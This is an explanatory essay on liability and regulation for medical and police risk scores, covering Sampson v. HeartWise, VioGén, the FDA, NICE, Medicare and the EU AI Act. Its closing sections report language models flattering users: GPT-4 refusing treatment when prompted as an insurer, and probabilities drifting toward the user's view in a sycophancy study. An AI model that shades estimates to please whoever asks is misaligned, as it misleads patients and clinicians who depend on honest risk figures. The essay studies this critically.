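The third defence, that someone else was responsible, was central to an Alabama case about a man who died after screening software reported normal results. The opinion, *Alicia Marie Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation* (FindLaw), describes how the tests and decisions were divided between a clinic and a software company.

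Joshua Sampson was 29. His father had died of a congenital heart defect in December 2014, and the family wanted to know whether anyone had inherited it. In August 2015 he went to Isaac Health, a clinic owned by two family doctors, William Nixon and Jeffrey Saylor. The clinic licensed a screening programme of up to 31 tests from HeartWise, a company in Texas. Clinic staff did the tests and sent the measurements to HeartWise, whose employees typed them into its software. The software compared each result with set protocols and labelled it "normal" or "abnormal". No doctor at HeartWise reviewed the report.

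Sampson's report listed his heart ultrasound and ECG as normal, though it took the ECG result from the clinic's own reading. His mother says a nurse practitioner told him in September that he had a clean bill of health and did not suggest further heart tests. He collapsed and died on 5 October. A private autopsy attributed his death to hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a congenital thickening of the heart muscle.

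According to footnotes in Justia's *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation, et al*, Saylor testified that he had read the ECG himself. One of the family's experts agreed that it could be read as normal, while another, a cardiologist, thought its quality was too poor to interpret. Saylor also said that nobody had interpreted the ultrasound images before Sampson died. The clinic's "normal" result for that scan came from software, which had classified measurements that a technician took from the images.

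Sampson's widow, Alicia, sued for wrongful death on two theories, negligence and fraud. The trial court ruled for every defendant without a trial. In May 2023 the Alabama Supreme Court upheld only part of that judgment:

| Defendant | Negligence | Fraud |
|---|---|---|
| HeartWise | Won | Must face the claim |
| Isaac Health | Must face the claim | Won |
| Nixon and Saylor | Must face the claim | Not accused |

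The court revived the negligence claims against the clinic and its doctors because the trial court had dismissed those claims though the defendants had never asked it to. The Supreme Court therefore did not decide whether a "normal" report excuses a doctor who orders no further tests. One justice would have let the dismissal stand because the widow had not objected to the error in the trial court.

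HeartWise won on negligence partly because of its licence agreement. One clause left the clinic with "final decision-making authority with respect to patient care", and another allowed it to continue practising medicine as before. The court used the agreement to determine each side's responsibilities. HeartWise had to supply the software, enter the measurements correctly and send back the report, while the doctors had to interpret scans, make a diagnosis and decide whether to refer Sampson to a cardiologist.

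Bettelheim's explanation, that the developer escaped liability because the licence left final decisions to doctors, omits the fraud claim and overstates the effect of the clause. The court accepted that a serious mistake in a report could foreseeably injure a patient, and it treated accurate data entry and accurate protocols as HeartWise's responsibility. But the widow had not alleged a failure in either and had no evidence of one. Her experts did not say that the programme was badly designed. She had also conceded that Alabama's medical malpractice statute did not apply to HeartWise, although most of her allegations concerned medical care. A patient who sued the developer over a model's low estimates and could prove they were wrong would have a stronger case, even under the same licence.

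The fraud claim against HeartWise survived because of the company's public statements. Its brochure promised that the assessment "eliminates months of experimentation finding the right diagnosis" for conditions including heart disease. Sampson's mother testified that the family had looked at the company's website before making appointments. She didn't know exactly what her son had read there, and thought his sister's recommendation alone would have been enough for him to go, but the court held that a jury could find he had relied on the website. The fraud claim against the clinic failed because he had seen the brochure and sign in its waiting room only after arriving for his appointment.

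The court did not decide whether the advertising was false or whether it caused the death, because HeartWise had not raised those points in the trial court. Even so, a company whose contract with a clinic describes its product as only an aid can face a claim if it promises patients more.

The family's cardiologist, Joseph Salloum, said the results revealed little about Sampson's danger because the programme was never meant to show whether someone was at risk of sudden cardiac death. He considered it suitable for people in their fifties, since it looked for conditions such as narrowed neck arteries that hardly ever affect someone of 29. He blamed the clinic for using it on Sampson and did not criticise HeartWise. The same objection would apply if a model correctly gave a patient a low risk of a heart attack and the doctor cited that estimate as a reason not to look for a torn aorta.

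### What contract terms can and cannot do

A clause that leaves decisions to the user mainly affects the dispute between the developer and the clinic, because the patient has not signed it and may not know it exists. The clause can help a developer show that it never took on a particular task, as in *Sampson*, but it does not help the doctor. A doctor who says that the model decided has to explain why the clinic agreed in writing to leave decisions to the doctor.

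Contracts can also contain an *indemnification clause*, in which one party promises to cover the other's losses. If a clinic has indemnified a developer and a patient wins a case against the developer, the clinic pays. Glenn Cohen, a law professor at Harvard, told Medical Brief that the parties may blame one another and may already have shifted liability by contract. He added that patients may struggle to get information about how a product works, propose a reasonable alternative design, or prove that the AI caused the harm. Michelle Mello, a law professor at Stanford, was more confident that courts can resolve the legal issues.

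When a hospital, a developer and a doctor each blame the others, the patient may have to sue all three. In *Sampson*, the claims against different defendants relied on different legal theories, and almost eight years passed between the patient's death and a ruling that only allowed parts of the case to continue.

### VioGén and the Spanish state

Public authorities make similar arguments when they fail to protect someone. The best-documented example is Spain's VioGén system, which the Interior Ministry introduced in 2007. When a woman reports violence by a partner or former partner, a police officer fills in a questionnaire of about 35 questions on matters such as threats, weapons, jealousy and earlier attacks. A formula turns the answers into one of five ratings: negligible, low, medium, high or extreme. The rating helps determine how often the police contact her and what protection she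 gets, and they reassess her later. Officers can raise an initial rating they think is too low, but they leave it unchanged in about 95% of cases.

Satariano and Toll Pifarré investigated VioGén for *The New York Times* in 2024. They described the case of Lobna Hemid, who reported her husband's violence to the police near Madrid in January 2022. VioGén rated her risk as low, and seven weeks later he killed her. According to government figures they cited, since 2007 current or former partners had killed at least 247 women after VioGén assessed them. In a judicial review of 98 of those killings, VioGén had rated the risk as negligible or low for 55 of the women.

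These figures don't establish that the formula is worse than an officer's unaided judgment. Most women assessed get one of the two lowest ratings, so many of the killings will be in that group even if the formula ranks women well. If 80% of women had those ratings, for example, and 55 of the 98 women killed were among them, women with higher ratings were about three times as likely to be killed. Higher ratings also bring more protection, which may have prevented some killings and made the difference look smaller.

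The label "low" is easier to criticise. The Interior Ministry told the newspaper that about 14% of women rated low risk, and 8% of those rated negligible risk, had reported being harmed again. A one-in-seven chance of further violence is low only compared with the risk to other women in the system. An officer who withholds protection because the rating is "low" may be accepting a risk that few people would accept if they saw the number.

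A Spanish court has considered such a rating in a claim against the state. In 2016 Stefany González Escarramán, a mother of two living near Seville, reported her husband to the Civil Guard, a national police force. The officers' assessment rated her risk as low, and a judge refused her a protection order. About a month later her husband killed her. In 2020 the Audiencia Nacional, a national court that hears claims against ministries, ordered the Interior Ministry to pay her family €180,000.

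The court faulted how the officers had assessed the danger. It expected them to go beyond the formalities of taking a complaint and look for information that would have given a more accurate picture. Completing the questionnaire was therefore not enough, and the judge's refusal of an order did not relieve the police of responsibility. The ruling concerned the officers' inquiries, so it doesn't establish that the formula was defective. It would be less helpful to a family whose relative got a low rating after a thorough investigation.

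Spanish law also makes such claims easier than elsewhere. The constitution entitles people to compensation for harm caused by the operation of public services, and a claimant doesn't have to prove that a particular officer was negligent. But in the United States, the Supreme Court held in *Castle Rock v. Gonzales* (2005) that a woman had no constitutional right to have the police enforce a restraining order against her husband, who had killed their three daughters.

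The European Court of Human Rights takes a position between the two. In *Kurt v. Austria* (2021), a father shot his son at school after the police had barred him from the family home. The court held that authorities must make an "autonomous, proactive and comprehensive" assessment of the risk in domestic-violence cases, and that judges must assess the authorities' decision by what the authorities knew at the time. It found, by ten votes to seven, that Austria had met its obligations. A standard questionnaire can help the police to meet this duty, but "autonomous" means that they can't rely only on what the victim tells them, so a rating calculated from her answers alone would be a poor defence.

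### Notes that cite a score

A doctor who expects to need a defence can write the estimate in the patient's notes. A note made at the time is good evidence of what the doctor knew, and it may counter hindsight. But it also proves that the doctor knew of the risk. A court that reads "AI risk of heart attack 0.5%, no troponin" will see that the doctor considered a heart attack possible and decided against the test, but will find no reason other than the number.

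Berz argues that doctors should record how they interpreted a model's output as well as the output itself. In the chest-pain case, a useful note would name the model and its version, list the information the doctor gave it, and state the threshold below which the hospital doesn't test. It would also describe what the doctor found on examination, preferably before seeing the estimate, and what the patient wanted after hearing about the risk. Such a note takes longer to write, but writing it might reveal a reason to order the test. If software automatically inserts the score and a stock sentence into every chart, the note doesn't show that the doctor considered the score.

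Missing records can also count against a defendant. In *Keefe v The Isle of Man Steam Packet Co* (2010), an employer had not carried out legally required noise assessments. When a worker claimed for hearing loss, the Court of Appeal viewed the worker's evidence more favourably and the employer's with scepticism. But in *Shawe-Lincoln v Neelakandan* (2012), a court refused to draw a similar conclusion from a missing call log, because nobody had a duty to keep it. Berz concludes that if a hospital has a duty to keep a model's outputs and fails to do so, a court may resolve the uncertainty against it. The patient would still have the burden of proof.

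The EU's AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to keep the systems' automatic logs for at least six months, but Sampson's widow filed her lawsuit almost two years after he died. A hospital that deleted its logs after six months could face a similar claim with no way to show what the model had estimated or why.

There is more evidence about defensive testing than about defensive omissions. In Studdert and colleagues' 2005 survey of 824 Pennsylvania specialists, 93% said they practised defensive medicine, most often by ordering tests or making referrals they thought unnecessary. The survey predates current AI and can't show how many doctors cite a low score for legal protection, but it suggests that fear of a lawsuit usually leads doctors to do more. Doctors would have to see a low estimate as reliable protection before it reversed that habit. A careful doctor has little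 reason to see it that way, because no appellate court has yet accepted one as a complete defence in a case like the chest-pain example.

### The American Medical Association's proposal

Doctors' organisations want legislators to provide that protection. Under current law, the clinician or hospital usually bears the risk. Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, says in *The liability battle over medical AI is coming* (Tanner, 2026) that health care providers are liable in most US states when something goes wrong with an AI tool.

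The American Medical Association (AMA) had already asked for limits on physicians' liability for AI errors in its *white house ai action plan*. In autumn 2026 it published a more detailed scheme that assigns separate responsibilities to physicians, developers and the organisations that deploy AI. *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) summarises the AMA's main argument that physicians shouldn't have to stand between clinical AI and patient harm when they don't control much of the technology's development and use. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the scheme also targets the indemnification clauses in vendors' contracts.

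In November the AMA called for federal and state laws to put this into practice. Bettelheim reports that the laws would protect physicians from liability when they use an AI product as intended and it injures a patient. AI companies would have to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance. A hospital, insurer or vendor that requires doctors to use a particular product would be responsible for harmful errors.

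The strongest argument for the proposal is that doctors often can't check an estimate. The developer knows how the model was built and tested, and the hospital can follow up thousands of patients, while a doctor sees a number on a screen. Making the developer and the hospital pay gives them a reason to find errors that affect many patients. The argument applies most strongly to doctors whose employers require them to use a model.

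The proposal is less convincing when the doctor could easily have avoided the harm. The doctor in the chest-pain case couldn't audit the model but could have ordered a blood test. If the law protected doctors who followed the model but not those who overruled it, it would encourage them to accept low estimates even when the patient looked ill. Much would depend on the words "as intended". If the manufacturer instructed doctors to use the model alongside a troponin test, the doctor who skipped the test would have no protection. If the manufacturer stated only that the model "supports clinical decisions", both sides could claim that the wording favoured them.

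Protecting doctors could also leave patients with no one to sue. If Alabama had had such a law and it had covered the HeartWise software, Nixon and Saylor might have escaped the negligence claim by showing that they had used the programme as intended. HeartWise had already defeated that claim by arguing that medical decisions belonged to the doctors. The insurance the AMA demands would ensure that a company can pay, but a patient must first prove that the company is liable. A workable law would have to transfer any liability it removes from the doctor to the developer or hospital.

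Hospitals partly agree with the AMA. Bettelheim reports that they generally want developers and vendors to be responsible for monitoring their systems' performance, because hospitals find it hard to identify flaws in a "black box". But the AMA would hold hospitals responsible for any products they require doctors to use. Anderson describes a standoff between health systems and the leading AI companies over who will control and be responsible for AI agents, which can act with little supervision.

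Device makers have concentrated on regulation. Their trade group, AdvaMed, wants the US Food and Drug Administration to keep its current approach to evaluating devices that use generative AI, and to avoid monitoring requirements that add burdens regardless of a product's risk. Less monitoring after a product's release would make it harder to learn that the product's low estimates were wrong, for everyone including the doctors whom the AMA wants to protect.

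Some developers may accept part of the liability voluntarily. Anderson points to Doctronic, which is testing AI-assisted prescription renewals in Utah and has bought malpractice insurance. Anderson also says that the state was considering shared liability. Renewing an existing prescription is a much narrower task than deciding that a patient with chest pain doesn't need a blood test, so an insurer's willingness to cover renewals is weak evidence of what it would cost to insure that decision.

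## How regulators treat risk scores

In the United States, whether a regulator has checked the software behind a risk estimate depends on whether that software counts as a medical device. A doctor who relies on a low estimate may therefore be wrong to assume that it was checked. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates devices, but a 2016 law, the 21st Century Cures Act, removed some software for health professionals from that category. Other bodies restrict what people may do with a score, regardless of which software produced it.

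### Which software escapes FDA regulation

The FDA calls software that helps people make decisions about a patient's care *clinical decision support*. According to FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), it falls outside device regulation only if it meets all four of the law's criteria:

1. It doesn't analyse medical images, signals from laboratory instruments or patterns such as ECG waveforms.
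2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as symptoms, single test results or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

The first criterion rules out an ECG classifier, the most realistic source of the 0.5% figure in the chest-pain case. The third rules out software that advises patients directly.

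All four criteria concern what the developer intends the software to do. A doctor who asks a general-purpose chatbot for the probability of a heart attack may therefore be using a product that its developer never submitted to the FDA as a medical device.

### Why the 2022 guidance treated a probability as a diagnosis

The previous version, the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2022), interpreted the third criterion narrowly. Software failed the criterion if it provided a "specific preventive, diagnostic, or treatment output or directive", and the FDA counted any risk probability or risk score for a specific disease as one. A program that displayed "heart attack: 0.5%" would have failed even if it used only typed-in facts and explained its formula.

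A probability doesn't tell a doctor what to do unless the doctor also weighs the harm of acting unnecessarily against the harm of failing to act. The FDA was still concerned that a single answer would encourage *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's suggestion. This bias can lead people to follow bad advice, or to do nothing because the system didn't prompt them to act. The FDA thought it more likely when software gives one answer instead of a list of options, because the user is then less likely to look for other information. Urgency makes the problem worse by leaving less time to look.

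The chest-pain case closely fits this description, but the FDA offered little evidence. It cited a 2004 aerospace conference paper for the claim about single answers, and no study of doctors reading risk scores.

According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), critics of the 2022 guidance, including the current chairman of the Senate's health committee, argued that the FDA had imposed conditions that arguably had no basis in the statute and discouraged innovation. The statute's wording gives the first objection some support, since the third criterion mentions neither risk scores nor the number of options that software must offer.

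### The January 2026 revision

The FDA replaced the guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued the new version with a minor correction on 29 January. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) compares the old and new versions. It notes that the FDA deleted the statement about risk scores and didn't seek public comment, which is unusual for changes of this size.

The FDA announced *enforcement discretion* rather than declaring that risk scores meet the third criterion. This means that it doesn't intend to enforce the device requirements for software that gives a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate, provided that the software meets the other criteria. For developers the result is much the same as an exemption, but Gonzalez and Newberger point out that the FDA can withdraw its discretion later.

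The guidance pairs examples that qualify with similar ones that don't:

| Enforcement discretion | Still under FDA oversight |
|---|---|
| Risk of future cardiovascular events, based on weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood marker of heart strain | Risk of a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours |
| Risk of death or complications 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | Risk of death during surgery or the hospital stay, based on near real-time measurements and meant to guide immediate action |
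| Recommended care for chronic low back pain | Recommended care for acute back pain after an injury |
| Likely diagnosis based on symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values | Definitive diagnosis based on images or waveforms |

The FDA still regulates software that identifies possible heart attacks from ECG reports and cardiac blood tests, and software that warns of sepsis. A tool designed to rule out heart attacks in an emergency department would therefore still be regulated as a device. The revision matters more for less urgent decisions, such as whether to refer someone with occasional chest discomfort to a cardiologist.

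The boundary between the two columns is unclear. Gonzalez and Newberger note that the FDA did not specify how long a score's time horizon must be to qualify, beyond excluding 24 hours. Emergency doctors commonly use the risk of a cardiac event within 30 days. If a developer offered a 30-day score for planning long-term care, an emergency doctor could still use it to decide whether to send a patient home, and could not tell from the number that the FDA had never reviewed it for that purpose.

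In the diagnosis example, the software may present a single diagnosis when the alternatives are "highly improbable", so the FDA's discretion depends on low estimates that the agency doesn't check. Suppose a program estimates that a patient with recurring headaches has a 0.5% chance of a brain tumour and displays only "migraine". The doctor never sees the 0.5% and can't judge whether it is low enough to skip a scan.

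### Why a lack of FDA review is not evidence of safety

Software can now give doctors a risk score even if the FDA hasn't examined how often its low estimates are wrong. The agency does recommend that developers seeking to meet the fourth criterion identify the intended patients and required inputs, describe the data behind the algorithm, and report validation results, including any groups in which performance is untested or highly variable. The output should also alert the doctor to missing information. If a program uses a troponin result and none is available, the doctor should see that next to the estimate.

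These are recommendations, and they set no minimum accuracy. A developer could report an excellent AUROC without saying how many patients had estimates below 1% or what happened to them. Gonzalez and Newberger also think the 2026 version calls for less detailed disclosure than the 2022 one. They welcome this for companies with complex or proprietary algorithms, but warn that risk scores that haven't been properly validated may endanger patients.

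The FDA applies enforcement discretion to a type of software without testing the individual products, so a doctor can't treat it as a finding that a particular score is accurate. The fourth criterion further weakens the case for using a low score to justify not acting, because software meets it only if doctors are not supposed to rely primarily on its recommendations. A doctor who says "I skipped the test because the score was low" is describing the kind of reliance that the criterion is meant to prevent.

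Sheppard Mullin's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* (2026) reports that on 7 January the FDA also withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software. The decision-support guidance reissued three weeks later still refers readers to the withdrawn document.

### NICE's advice on self-harm

NICE, the NHS's guidance body, is much stricter about the use of risk scores for people who have harmed themselves. *Self-harm* (2024) tells staff not to use risk tools, scales, or categories of low, medium and high risk to predict suicide or further self-harm, or to decide who gets treatment and who can go home. Staff should focus instead on each person's needs and safety. Mental health professionals should also prepare a *risk formulation*, an account of how the person's difficulties, strengths and circumstances fit together, to inform the care plan.

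The advice covers AI as well as paper checklists. NICE's *Evidence review for risk assessment and formulation* (2022) set out to examine the benefits and harms of risk assessment, including tools that use machine learning. It found no study that compared risk assessment with no risk assessment. It included two studies, one of 7,612 people at four hospitals in Manchester and Salford and one of 3,491 hospital visits. Both compared assessments by different types of staff, and neither found that one profession's assessments were better overall at identifying who would harm themselves again within a year.

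The committee relied mainly on its members' experience. They had seen services refuse some treatments to people who weren't rated "high risk", and they worried that tools could make it easier to withhold care even when the ratings were wrong. A fixed label could also lead staff to miss new dangers, because a person's risk changes. The committee accepted that tools might be useful alongside a clinical assessment, but judged that the harms outweighed this benefit.

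This is weak evidence that risk tools cause harm. The literature search dates from November 2020, before today's models. The committee decided not to recommend research on machine learning because it thought new evidence was unlikely to change practice. That seems too pessimistic. Doctors' unaided judgement also misses people in danger, as Mullainathan and Obermeyer found with heart attacks, and a trial could show whether a better model would help.

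A stronger argument for the advice doesn't depend on how accurate the tools are. The action-threshold formula includes only the benefit of averting the event the model predicts, but someone who has self-harmed may need help with distress, debt or depression whether or not they are likely to do it again. Even a correct low estimate therefore doesn't show that the person can go without help.

When the NICE committee met, some services were still using risk tools to decide who gets care. NICE states that its guidelines are not mandatory and do not override a professional's responsibility to make decisions suited to the individual. But a "low risk" score would be a poor excuse for sending someone home, because the clinician would have to explain why they had departed from national guidance.

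### Medicare's rules for private insurers

In the United States, many people on Medicare get their benefits through private Medicare Advantage plans. These plans can refuse to pay for care they consider unnecessary, and some use algorithms to help them decide. (Traditional Medicare is also piloting AI in authorisation decisions.) The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, set new rules for the plans in 2023 and explained them in *Frequently Asked Questions related to Coverage Criteria and Utilization Management Requirements* (2024).

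A health plan may use an algorithm to help make a coverage decision, but it must consider the patient's medical history, the physician's recommendations and the clinical notes. It may not use an algorithm that decides coverage from a larger data set instead of this information, and it may not refuse a hospital admission based on an algorithm alone.

CMS gives the example of a patient recovering in a nursing facility after leaving hospital. Software may predict how long the patient will need to stay, but the patient's health plan can't end the care based on that prediction alone. Someone must first reassess the patient and find that they no longer need that level of care.

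Suppose the software predicts a stay of 14 days. On day 14, an examination can show whether the patient can manage without skilled care. There is little reason to rely on the prediction when someone can check the patient directly, however accurate the software is on average. The same reasoning applies to the skipped blood test in the chest-pain case.

The rules also limit the criteria that plans use to refuse care. A plan may write its own criteria only where Medicare's are incomplete, and it must publish them online, free for anyone to read. AI may not change the criteria over time or apply unpublished ones. The criteria must be supported by widely used treatment guidelines or strong research, such as large randomised trials or prospective studies designed to answer the relevant question. The plan must also show that the clinical benefits are highly likely to outweigh any clinical harms,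 including harm from delayed or reduced access to care.

This standard is harder to meet than the cost calculation in the chest-pain example, which counted the money saved by not testing. Under the Medicare rules, saving money is not a clinical benefit, so a plan would have to show that patients were better off without the test.

If a patient appeals a plan's decision to end care in a nursing facility, the plan has to explain the decision in detail and prove that it was correct, and a predicted stay of 14 days would not be enough to do that.

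The rules are less clear about how much a plan may rely on a prediction when it has also looked at the patient's records. A reviewer could glance at the notes and then follow the software. CMS (2025) announced in April that it would not finalise a proposal for further AI "guardrails" in Medicare Advantage, which left the 2023 requirements in place. These requirements apply to insurers' coverage decisions, so they wouldn't have stopped the doctor in the chest-pain case from skipping the test.

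### Human oversight under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places duties on the companies that supply high-risk AI systems and the organisations that use them. High-risk systems include AI medical devices that need certification by an outside body, systems for triaging emergency patients, and systems that police use to assess someone's risk of becoming a victim of crime.

That last category resembles Spain's VioGén. But the Act defines AI as software that infers how to produce its outputs, and its preamble excludes systems that only follow rules written by people. A simple points score such as TIMI may therefore fall outside the Act, and a formula applied to a police questionnaire could be a borderline case, although a wrong low score is just as dangerous to a patient or victim whether or not the Act covers the tool.

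Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, suppliers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand a system's limitations, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, and disregard or override it. Under Article 26, organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Suppliers must also state the system's accuracy in its instructions, but the Act sets no maximum rate of missed cases.

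Low estimates are harder to oversee than high ones. If a model flags 50 of 1,000 patients, a doctor can examine those 50 and dismiss the false alarms. To find the patients the model wrongly cleared, the doctor would have to examine the other 950, which is the work the model was supposed to save. The right to override a low estimate is of little use if nobody has a reason to look at the patient again. To catch these errors, a hospital could review a random sample of cleared patients, or let nurses and patients request a second look.

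The EU AI Act was originally going to impose duties on systems such as emergency triage and police risk assessment from 2 August 2026, and on AI in regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2027. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to postpone these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Under that timetable, a hospital or police force that relies on a low score in December 2026 does not yet have to meet the Act's oversight duties or keep logs for six months.

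### Who checks the threshold

A regulator can control the number a model produces, the threshold below which people don't act, or the decision itself. The four sets of rules divide up as follows:

| | Number | Threshold | Decision | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA | Yes, if it regulates the software as a device | Only if it is part of the device | No | Depends on the type of device; for exempt software, a recommended description of the data and validation |
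| NICE | Advises against using it to predict self-harm or suicide | Advises against risk categories | Yes, as non-binding advice | An assessment of the person's needs and safety |
| Medicare Advantage | No, although plans should check for bias | Yes, if the plan uses it as a coverage criterion | Yes | Guidelines or strong research for the criterion, and the patient's own records for the decision |
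| EU AI Act | Yes, for high-risk systems | Only if it is part of the system | Partly, through human oversight | Testing, technical documentation and stated accuracy |

A hospital's own threshold can escape all of these rules. Suppose a hospital buys a well-validated model that displays only a probability, and tells its doctors not to test patients below 0.5%. On the illustrative costs used earlier, the threshold should be 0.17%, so the hospital would skip worthwhile tests for every patient whose risk was between the two figures. The FDA could have reviewed the model thoroughly without seeing the hospital's policy. The Medicare rules would require an insurer to publish and justify such a cut-off if it used one to refuse payment, but they don't require the same of a hospital that tells its doctors not to order the test.

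## Incentives to produce low estimates

A hospital that wants to order fewer tests can raise the risk threshold for ordering them, but it may then have to defend the written policy. It can also keep a low threshold and buy a model that gives lower risk estimates. Fewer patients then get the test, while the policy looks as careful as before.

### Who gains from a low number

An insurer that collects a fixed premium saves money when a low estimate makes a scan seem unnecessary. An understaffed police force has fewer people to protect if more victims get a low risk rating. A low estimate in the notes may help a doctor after a bad outcome, while a high one may hurt. Mock jurors judged radiologists more harshly for missing something the AI had flagged, so a hospital whose doctors sometimes overrule alarms might be safer in court with a model that raises fewer alarms.

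Other incentives push estimates up. A hospital that charges for each test earns more when risks look high. A developer has a reason to overstate risks if patients can sue over missed cases but not over needless tests. A motive is therefore weak evidence that an estimate is distorted, and it helps to know how the model could have been distorted.

### What training rewards

A model learns by adjusting its estimates to reduce a penalty, and the formula for the penalty determines which estimates are best. Under a *proper scoring rule*, a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probability. The Brier score is one such rule. Another is *log loss*, which developers commonly use to train classifiers. If a model reports a probability *q*, its penalty is −ln(*q*) when the event happens and −ln(1 − *q*) when it doesn't. If the true probability is *p*, the expected penalty is:

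−*p* × ln(*q*) − (1 − *p*) × ln(1 − *q*)

Under a logarithmic scoring rule, the expected penalty is smallest when the reported probability *q* equals the true probability *p*. For a patient with a 2% risk, the expected penalty is 0.098 for reporting 2%, and it rises to 0.126 for reporting 0.2% and 0.149 for reporting 10%.

Some reasonable-looking penalties can favor estimates below the actual risk. If a developer penalizes the absolute difference between the estimate and the outcome, then for a patient with a 2% risk of a heart attack, reporting 2% gives an expected penalty of 0.039, but reporting zero gives 0.020. Under this rule, the best report for any risk below 50% is zero. Rewarding a language model only for correct yes-or-no answers creates a similar problem. "No heart attack" is the best answer at a risk of 0.5% and also at 40%, so the reward doesn't train the model to distinguish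 between them. In both cases, the model would produce reassuring outputs even though nobody had asked for them.

### How a weighted penalty lowers every estimate

A developer can also start with a proper rule and change its weights. Suppose that doctors complain about false alarms, so the developer multiplies the penalty by *w* for every patient who turns out not to have the condition. The expected penalty becomes:

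−*p* × ln(*q*) − *w* × (1 − *p*) × ln(1 − *q*)

The best report is now:

*q* = *p* / [*p* + *w* × (1 − *p*)]

This divides the odds of the condition by *w*. If *w* is 10, a true risk of 2% becomes 0.02 / (0.02 + 9.8), or about 0.2%. Deleting nine in ten of the patients with the condition from the training data would have the same effect. Giving extra weight to patients who do have the condition has the opposite effect:

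| True risk | Best report if patients without the condition count 10 times | Best report if patients with the condition count 10 times |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.05% | 4.8% |
| 2% | 0.2% | 17% |
| 10% | 1.1% | 53% |
| 50% | 9.1% | 91% |

With the weights in the middle column, a hospital that tests patients whose estimated risk is above 0.17% would skip everyone whose true risk was below about 1.7%. The model would still rank patients in the same order, so the underestimation would not show up in its AUROC.

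Weighting is legitimate when a system must give a yes-or-no answer. In the middle column, a report of 50% corresponds to a true risk of 91%, which is the correct threshold for acting if a needless action is ten times as bad as a missed case. Presenting the weighted number as a probability is a deception or a mistake. If the developer discloses *w*, users can recover the true risk by multiplying the reported odds by *w*.

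In medical research, the familiar version of this error makes risk estimates too high. Developers often give rare events extra weight, or duplicate them in the training data, so that a model doesn't ignore them. *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* (van den Goorbergh et al., 2022) found that such corrections made models strongly overestimate risk without improving their AUROC. An unusual weight in a developer's code therefore doesn't prove that the developer wanted to reassure people.

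### Labels, cut-offs and selective reporting

Even a proper scoring rule only rewards accuracy about the outcome recorded in the training data. If hospital billing codes record 60% of heart attacks, a model trained and tested on those codes will turn a true risk of 0.5% into 0.3% and still look calibrated. Choosing a shorter period also lowers the number. A three-day risk is smaller than a 30-day risk, and users can't tell which one they are seeing if the screen displays only "risk of heart attack".

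Training an algorithm on a convenient measure has already led to too little care on a large scale. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial score that health systems used to choose patients for extra help. The developer had trained it to predict patients' costs, which are easy to measure, instead of how ill they were. Black patients had lower costs than equally ill white patients, so they got lower scores. Correcting this would have raised the Black share of patients who got extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. The score ranked patients by expected cost, not by probability of harm, and the bias could arise without anyone intending to deny care.

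An analyst can also produce a low estimate by choosing the "low risk" cut-off after seeing the results. Suppose a study covers 2,000 patients, ten of whom have heart attacks, and the model's scores are random numbers. The analyst puts the cut-off just below the lowest score among those ten. On average, about 180 patients will fall below it. The analyst can then truthfully report that none of the patients rated "low risk" had a heart attack, even though the scores are worthless and the choice of cut-off guaranteed the result.

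Selective reporting can make a tool's risk look low without anyone adjusting the estimate. If patients cleared by a tool have a true risk of 0.5%, a hospital that follows up 200 of them has a 37% chance of finding no missed cases. If ten hospitals each do this, there is a 99% chance that at least one will find none. A vendor can then advertise that hospital's record accurately, even though it understates the risk.

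### Asking a model to take the insurer's side

Users can influence a language model's output by changing its instructions, without retraining it. Harvard Magazine's *AI is Making Medical Decisions* (2025) reported an example that Isaac Kohane, a professor at Harvard Medical School and the editor of NEJM AI, described at a conference. The case was a short boy with low growth hormone levels and no clear cause. GPT-4 recommended growth hormone when prompted to assess him as a children's hormone specialist, but gave a scientifically grounded reason for refusing the treatment when prompted to respond as an insurance representative.

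This is one case, and GPT-4's output was a recommendation rather than a probability. Growth hormone is expensive, so taking the insurer's view could reasonably change the recommendation even if the boy's medical prospects stayed the same. A different recommendation therefore doesn't show that the model's estimate of those prospects changed. It would be more worrying if GPT-4 had also given the insurer a lower probability that the boy would benefit, because that probability should be the same whoever asks.

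Some evidence suggests that prompts can move probabilities too. *Quantifying Sycophancy as Deviations from Bayesian Rationality in LLMs* (Atwell et al., 2025) studied sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user, by comparing models' probabilities before and after introducing a user's view. The probabilities shifted significantly towards the outcome the user favoured. The shift sometimes made the models' reasoning less consistent with the rules of probability, but in a few cases it made the reasoning more consistent, since another person's opinion can be evidence. The study doesn't show how far an insurer's instructions would move a model's 0.5% estimate of the risk of a heart attack.

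An experiment could test whether a model's probability estimate depends on who is asking. Researchers would give the model the same patient several times, presenting the user as a cardiologist, an insurer or a hospital's lawyer. They would ask for the probability and the decision in separate conversations, as Yamin and colleagues did when they inferred cost ratios. If only the decision changed, the prompt would have altered the model's priorities. If the probability also fell when the user was an insurer, a low estimate given to an insurer would be poor evidence about the patient.

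Examples in a prompt can also steer a model, though not predictably. Kohane decided which patient in each of 200 simulated pairs should get priority, then compared his choices with those of three language models. According to Harvard Magazine, giving the models sample decisions brought GPT-4 closer to his choices but moved Claude further away. Kohane is more concerned about human feedback in training, which can teach a model whose perspective to prioritise. A hospital that buys such a model can't undo that training by writing a neutral prompt.

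### Medicare's AI authorisation pilot

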